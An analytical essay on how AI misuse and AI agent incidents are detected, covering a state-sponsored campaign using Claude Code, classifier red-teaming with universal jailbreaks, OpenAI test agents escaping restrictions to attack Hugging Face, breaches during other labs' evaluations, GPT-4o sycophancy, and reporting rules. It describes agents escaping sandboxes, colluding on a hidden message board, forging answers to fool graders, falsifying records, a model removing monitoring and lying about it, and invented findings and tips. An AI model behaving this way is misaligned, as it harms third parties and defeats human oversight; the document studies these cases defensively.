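Anthropic gives the groups it tracks labels beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group. The best known is GTG-1002, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its operators used many copies of Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and each technical task looked legitimate by itself.

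Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection, but doesn't identify the signal. The campaign's speed may have helped reveal it, because at its peak it made several requests per second, far more than a person could type.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It found that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It also estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The report gives no starting date for the campaign, so it is unknown how long the campaign ran before Anthropic detected it.

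The investigators could not take the transcripts at face value because Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work. A model's report of a break-in is therefore weak evidence that one took place, which may partly explain why there were far fewer confirmed intrusions than targets.

Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts had used more. It stood out because Claude carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Anthropic is now developing signals for this kind of behaviour, which standard lists of attack techniques don't cover.

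Outside experts complained that Anthropic's report on the cyberattack lacked evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who objected that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise (a technical trace, such as an internet address, that they can search for in their own records). *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes similar criticism from independent researchers. Anthropic's report doesn't name any victims or explain how the company linked the attackers to the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry said the company had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

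Others questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic and outside experts say effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people.

There are good reasons not to name victims, and none of these objections shows that Anthropic was wrong. But only Anthropic had the complete record, so outsiders had to trust its account of both the attack and the attacker. The company's September 2026 report gives outsiders more to check. It includes internet addresses, domains or names of malicious programs for several cyber operations, and for one Russian espionage group it cites a separate Microsoft report on the same method of attack.

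### A blocked request in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus.

The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic's analysts kept investigating because the application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work was to take place at a military institute. They discovered an unauthorised platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

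Anthropic banned all associated accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results. The detection worked well, but the bans did little to stop the people behind the accounts.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't name their institutions or countries. This protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's judgement that the project was worrying.

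Analysts can also look for misuse without waiting for a classifier to raise an alarm. Anthropic separately examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This approach can find work that the classifier wasn't meant to block, but analysts then have to decide which of many legitimate-looking projects are dangerous.

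### What hired attackers can measure

In red-teaming, people attack a system at the developer's request, and a bounty programme pays them for successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets round a model's safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. Each strategy had to work on eight questions about weapons. A model graded the answers against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

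| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer systems did better, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The time needed to find an attack also suggests an improvement. Participants found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

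Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, which includes the probe. No attack got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model. United Nations University puts the number of attempts at about 198,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, which means at most one in that many attempts.

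Results like these depend heavily on who is attacking. Bounty participants didn't find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe. Experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system shows only that a particular group failed to find one in the time it had.

The researchers ran the final system on real traffic, without letting it block anything, to see how often it would interrupt ordinary users. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, while the earlier system flagged 0.38%. In 10 million exchanges, that would be 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, including any real attempts at misuse, although United Nations University calls it a false positive rate. Since almost all traffic is presumably harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. The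 figure doesn't show how many of the 5,000 flags would be correct, or how many real attempts the system would miss.

A real attacker may also want something different from what the test measures. Someone with one question needs an attack that works on that question, but the test wouldn't count an attack as high-risk if it worked on only five of the eight questions. The attacker may be an expert who needs only a missing detail, or may have months to spend. But getting past a classifier often makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Attackers on a live product also risk an investigation and a ban, which a test of the classifier alone leaves out.

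Attackers can also choose a less protected model. Anthropic describes a researcher working on bird flu who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers block this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, all the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. This was a success for the classifiers, but their red-teaming results would not include it or the help the researcher still received.

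### Dual use and verified access

Suppose someone asks a model to check whether a company's login page can be bypassed and to write a program that proves it. A security tester hired by the company and a thief both need this program, and their requests and the model's answers could be identical. The difference is whether the company gave permission. The only evidence of that in the conversation may be the user's word, and GTG-1002's operators falsely said they were testers.

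A classifier that blocks all requests to find security flaws would stop honest testers from finding the flaws before criminals do, but allowing all such requests would help criminals too. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's compromise for its most capable models. The company blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and routes riskier dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using the models for such work.

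A request is less suspicious when it comes from a verified account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals hold 1 in 20 of the unverified accounts that ask for the login program, but only 1 in 1,000 of the verified ones. The request alone would then be little reason to suspect a verified tester. An attack on a company that isn't one of the tester's clients would be much more suspicious, but the developer can't notice it without knowing who the clients are.

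Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about biology, and now thinks that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. In two of its five biological cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Restricting access to trusted users may mainly hurt honest people who are hard to verify, such as students and independent researchers.

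Verified accounts are also attractive to criminals. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen ways to get hold of an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

A background check doesn't establish someone's intentions either. One attacker claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies, both of which the attacker had broken into and extorted. A verification programme might reasonably accept such payments as evidence that an applicant is an honest tester.

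## How long detection took in the incidents of 2026

In several of the most serious incidents of 2026, the attackers were AI agents that companies were putting through security tests. The companies or their contractors took between about nine days and more than 12 weeks to detect the attacks, although they had set the tasks and held the records, which should have made detection fairly easy.

Those figures are detection lags, each the time from an event to the moment when someone able to respond recognises it. A lag's length depends on which event marks the start and what counts as recognition. Both are debatable even in the best-documented case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

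### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

OpenAI did not intend these agents to reach the open internet or each other. They could use only a few services, including Artifactory, a store of software packages inside the company's research network. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other there, and on 26 May some of them used it to get onto the internet. OpenAI's published timeline includes five occasions when its staff received information that, in hindsight, pointed to the problem.

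| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response | Days until the breach began (11 July) | Days until OpenAI made the connection (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents' messages and unauthorised internet access | None described | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool reports probing of the research network | Staff investigate and let the test continue | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July | Artifactory has failed, and staff find that someone has taken it over | Staff shut it down and rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July | 6 | 15 |
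| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by AI agents | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Already over | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Staff investigate and stop the tests | Already over | 1 |

The internal team noticed the internet access at around the time agents first gained it. If that team counts as able to respond, the detection lag was close to zero. But the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July, so their lag was at least 54 days, counted from the first note on 12 May.

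The alert of 27 June also came quickly. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, and the tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

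Staff discovered the administrator access on 5 July, nearly nine days after agents had obtained it, and only because the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory. Agents that put less load on it might have kept their access for longer. OpenAI revoked the credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and had a rebuilt service running early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had regained internet access, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

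OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 19 July. In the meantime, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, according to METR. That is an average of roughly 550 an hour from the first message to the end of 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that it discovered the intrusion when this system correlated several of them. Hugging Face doesn't give the exact time of the discovery. The agents first obtained data from one of its production servers early on Saturday 11 July, and the company announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, so detection took at most about five days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious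 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed it down.

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. The first commercial models it tried to use for its analysis blocked its requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

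The alert that finally set off OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July, when a security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which agents were attacking. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from the same set because its attacker had used them. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation, so it might eventually have made the connection itself.

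The alert therefore came a little over eight days after the first theft of data, and the connection came about nine days after it. Both intervals are about three days longer if counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

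Almost all of these detection dates come from OpenAI. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. They could independently study what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not what OpenAI's staff knew.

### Three kinds of failure

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the case as one in which the company missed warnings or failed to act on them. Missing a warning and failing to act on one are different failures that need different remedies.

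From 8 to 19 July, the main failure was that no suitable monitor was in place. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring mainly covered its employees' coding work, and the company did not apply it to these tests.

The behaviour missed here was common enough that a small random sample of transcripts would probably have included it. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board made up about 4% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of theirs. With 90,000 agents, the chance would still have been about 74%. The transcripts were extremely long, so reading 100 would have taken people a great deal of time, but a model could have done a first reading. If there were 30,000 agents, a monitor with the 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate used in earlier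 examples would have flagged about 1,080 of the 1,200, along with about 29 harmless agents.

Evidence had appeared even earlier, during training. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one training run behind the main model in the attack, it found that agents had increasingly probed infrastructure that was out of bounds as training went on. They sometimes received rewards for tasks they had completed this way. OpenAI therefore had records of the tendency before the test began, but had not searched them for it.

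On 27 June a sensor detected the activity, but people misjudged what it had found, a mistake that more sensors would not have corrected. Tracing the activity to a hacking test may have reassured them, because agents taking such a test are supposed to probe networks. But this test did not allow agents to probe that network.

OpenAI now expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if its monitors page them and they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June test should have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the behaviour was real. On 19 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

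The third failure was that nobody put three facts together. One team had seen the messages in May, and responders had seen them again in June. In July, other evidence showed that agents had taken over the service carrying the messages. Someone with all three facts might have concluded that the agents were cooperating and would look for another way out. OpenAI instead treated the July compromise largely as a flaw in Artifactory. It fixed the flaw, reported it to the software's maker, and restarted the tests two days later.

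By 17 July Hugging Face had announced an attack by a swarm of AI agents, and OpenAI had contacted the company about it. OpenAI had run a swarm of agents on hacking tasks that week and knew that earlier agents had escaped their restrictions. It still took three more days and a list of credentials to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. Many groups could have been running such agents, so the credentials were far better evidence than a general resemblance.

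### What chain-of-thought monitoring might have changed

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. On that estimate, the page would have come by early on 10 July, at least nine days before the actual alert.

The estimate is plausible because these agents' chains of thought were explicit about the attempts, although the agents falsified parts of some of their records. METR quotes one agent that greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and noted that it had found other agents. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. A monitor with access to this reasoning would not have needed to infer the agents' intentions from their network traffic.

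But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, partly in response to it, so catching that incident is a weaker test than catching a new one. OpenAI doesn't say which action would have triggered the page or how many other pages the same settings would have produced that week. The June alert didn't lead to a pause, and a page might not have either. The estimate seems to be good evidence that the information was available, but much weaker evidence that staff would have prevented the breach.

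OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, which checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run, on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI also found that its usual cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but this is less useful because the assigned task was to write attacks, so those classifiers would presumably have flagged obedient agents too.

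OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight also makes those signals look clearer than they were, because a timeline written after the incident includes the port sweep of 27 June but leaves out the other alerts that staff dealt with that month. Without knowing how many other alerts there were, it is hard to judge how reasonable it was to let the run continue. The decision would look like a common kind of error if there were hundreds, nearly all from ordinary testing, but much worse if there were only a few.

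This excuse is more convincing for June than for July, because by 5 July staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and it takes little hindsight to see that this was serious. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. She also notes that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how clearly the prompt explained the limits of the test.

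### Breaches found later at other companies

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and other developers then reported that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Detection lag | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (Hugging Face by 16 July) | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | About 9 days | Live alert about other activity, then matching credentials |
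| Anthropic: three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | 12–16 weeks for the earliest breach | Later review of transcripts |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | About 7–13 weeks | Its testing contractor told it |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic began searching for signs of internet access on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found all three breaches by 24 July. It had held the relevant transcripts for up to 16 weeks without noticing the breaches.

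The breaches involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Finding the breaches required either a targeted search of the records or a monitor that read every run. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, as would checking before the tests whether the machines could reach the internet.

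When Anthropic published its findings, it had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had obtained credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude used basic techniques in all three cases, such as exploiting weak passwords.

When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, the security systems of PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed it after about an hour. That limited the damage, though 15 systems had already run the code. But recognising malicious software doesn't reveal who made it, and Anthropic learned of its own role only much later, from the July review.

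Google took much longer than Anthropic to tell the public. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, the breaches happened in May, during tests run by the security company Irregular, which told Google about them in late July. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed them on a Friday in September, after an article in the Wall Street Journal. The public therefore learned of the case from the press, about seven or eight weeks after Google did. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, observed that Google was at that point one of the only major AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

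Google says the model caused no damage and stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies. It compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, in which an organisation invites researchers to find and report flaws in its systems. The comparison is not very convincing, because these three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws. Google did inform the companies and the federal authorities, which matters more to the companies than a public statement. Publication mainly helps other developers, who can check their own tests for the same fault.

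Checking would have been worthwhile, because Google's and Anthropic's cases were alike. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes Google's breaches to a misconfiguration by its testing partner, Irregular, which was also the partner in Anthropic's three breaches. At both companies, one of the tests used a fictional target that shared its name with a real business, and the model attacked the real one. It is unclear how Irregular found Google's breaches, but it may have done so while investigating Anthropic's, since Anthropic contacted it about them on 27 July.

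Much less is known about Meta's case. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Hindustan Times adds that Irregular was involved. Neither gives a date for the breach or explains how Meta discovered it.

The lags in the table probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table includes only incidents that someone has found. A breach from April 2026 that takes a year to discover will not appear in any list until April 2027. The cases are also not independent. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed its incident, and OpenAI made its connection with Hugging Face's help. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the other lags might have been much longer.

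### The danger that the tests did not score

All the tests whose details are known measured how well a model could attack a target, not whether it would stay within the limits of the exercise. Nobody was watching closely enough to notice when a model went outside those limits.

According to OpenAI's figures for ExploitGym, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that gives up on such a task gets the same failing score as one that breaks into another company and still finds no solution, although the break-in is far more important for safety.

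The agents expected closer supervision than they had. METR found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to forge the answer to any task. They didn't simply submit the forgeries, because they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get forged answers past this check, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the forged answers would have passed, and the test would have overstated the models' ability and missed their misconduct.

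Both OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off their usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. This is a good reason to turn off anything that blocks an attack or tells the model to hold back, including the production set-up that can make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. But a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts staff can stay on, because it would not lower the score of an agent that stayed within bounds. OpenAI is now extending chain-of-thought monitoring to its evaluations and building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

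Measuring ability more accurately can also increase the danger. OpenAI let some of the agents reason far more than its products allow, to avoid underestimating them. It found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its restrictions and eventually join the message board. Monitoring is therefore most necessary in the long runs that give the best estimate of what a model can do.

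## Incidents that come to light from outside the developer

A developer that monitored every test and session would still miss some harms, because no single transcript shows them. Suppose someone tells a chatbot every evening about a plan to leave a steady job. Each reply is slightly too encouraging, but a reviewer who read only one would probably find nothing wrong. After six weeks the person resigns with no savings. The 42 replies together caused the harm, and most of it happened outside the conversation.

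Other incidents harm people who never used the system. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that this went undetected for 72 days. The police had only the tip, and Anthropic, which had the transcript, didn't know there was anything to look for.

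### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented failure that users noticed before the developer did was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

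The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet turned that work into a launch test. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these concerns against the good results, and it launched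 the update.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it also counted thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

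The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, about three days after the release began, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the full withdrawal took about five days.

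That is much faster than most of the agent break-ins of 2026 were detected. The fault was common and visible to users, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If 1 in 100,000 people who encountered a fault complained about it publicly, a trial with 50,000 users would produce half a complaint on average, while 500 million users would produce 5,000. But users only complain about what they recognise as a fault. The people flattery harms most are probably those who believe it, and they have little reason to report it.

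OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to feedback from hands-on testers. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results looked good. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it directly.

### Victims, journalists, researchers and courts

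Organisations that an agent attacks can notice the damage without access to the model, but whether they do depends on how closely they watch their own systems. Hugging Face found its intruders within days, whereas two of the organisations that Claude had broken into did not know about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them. Developers can take a long time to notify victims. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

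Journalists can collect many cases and find a pattern that no single case shows. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk for every group.

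Both claims can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B reoffend, and the tool has 60% recall and 60% precision in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. Outsiders can discover this gap, but people still have to decide whether it counts as a failure.

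Outside researchers can usually only send a system inputs and study its outputs, though developers sometimes give them more access. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025 with some safety filters relaxed. The models were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then, so the problem was not limited to that release.

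Courts can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Lawsuits can also reveal harm that developed over a long series of conversations. Techzine reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his suicidal thoughts. A court may take years to settle these allegations. Lawsuits also usually begin only after serious harm, so they are a poor source of early warning.

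### Why incident totals are not rates

Several organisations collect cases from these sources. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and its editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller catalogue of cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

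| Collection | What it counts |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms, or near harms, in which an AI system played a part |
| OECD monitor | Events in which AI led to harm, and hazards that could plausibly lead to it |
| METR's catalogue | Cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, whether or not anyone suffered harm |

The AI Incident Database could list the sycophantic update as a single incident, even though it affected millions of conversations. The update would not fit METR's catalogue, because it involved a chatbot rather than an agent.

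METR collected 44 cases. Eighteen came from its own capability tests, where it picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. METR could only include cases that a company had described in enough detail, so publishing more raises a company's count. The counts therefore don't measure how often Claude misbehaves compared with OpenAI's models.

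None of the 44 agents succeeded in disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs. This is only mildly reassuring, since an agent that succeeded would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

None of these collections can give an incident rate, because they lack a denominator, such as the number of sessions in which an incident could have happened. Incidents are also more likely to be reported when public attention is high. Suppose agents run 10 million sessions in March and 20 million in September, and 1 session in 100,000 goes wrong in both months. If the public hears of 5% of the 100 incidents in March and, after a scandal, 20% of the 200 in September, a database will record 5 incidents and then 40. The total rises eightfold although the agents are no more dangerous per session.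 Developers know the number of sessions, but correcting the total would also require the share of incidents that become public, which nobody knows.

According to TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, but by the writer's own tally the number is probably over 80.

In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggests creating a mandatory US repository of first-hand reports and linking incident reports to public registers of AI systems. Mandatory reports would depend less on press attention. A register would help less with estimating how often incidents occur relative to use, because it lists which systems exist, not how often people use them.

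### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Some laws already require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |
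| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The same serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
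| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, on lines similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't speed up detection. Anthropic's earliest break-in of 2026 went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and no such deadline would have started during that time. A short deadline may even give a company a small reason to search less thoroughly for incidents.

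Most of the definitions also require serious harm, so a case in which a chatbot flatters a user into leaving a job would not normally qualify. California's rule on deception is the main exception, but it covers deception only when it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's Office of Emergency Services must also let the public report incidents, which could reveal cases that developers have missed.

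The United States has no comparable nationwide duty. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. The bill had not become law by late October.

### The voluntary practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions one method of detection, planting "canaries", which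 are traps that raise an alarm when an agent gets somewhere it should not be able to reach. This method needs no judgement about the agent's reasoning.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that before restarting agents, a company check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the trajectory. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within two days of the company's repairs in July, so such a check might have been valuable. The article also recommends that companies notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them.

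The agencies use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI. They define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits, controls or security measures an operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies ask companies to report both to NIST and the NSA, even when no law requires it.

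An event that OpenAI disclosed in October is a good test of the definition. GPT-6 Astra was working on a user's code with a reference to follow. Because the reference had no monitor, Astra removed the monitoring from the user's code. When the user asked whether it had done so, Astra lied. The Vanguard USA's account mentions no resulting harm, so many people would call this a near miss.

The event is probably a full incident under the agencies' definition. Nobody had told Astra to remove the monitoring, which is a control that maintains human oversight, and the definition doesn't require harm. The word "significant" is harder to apply, because a company could argue that deleting one monitor from one piece of code was minor. The lie makes that argument less convincing, although the definition doesn't mention deception. If a reviewer had rejected Astra's change before it took effect, the event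 would more clearly have been a near miss.

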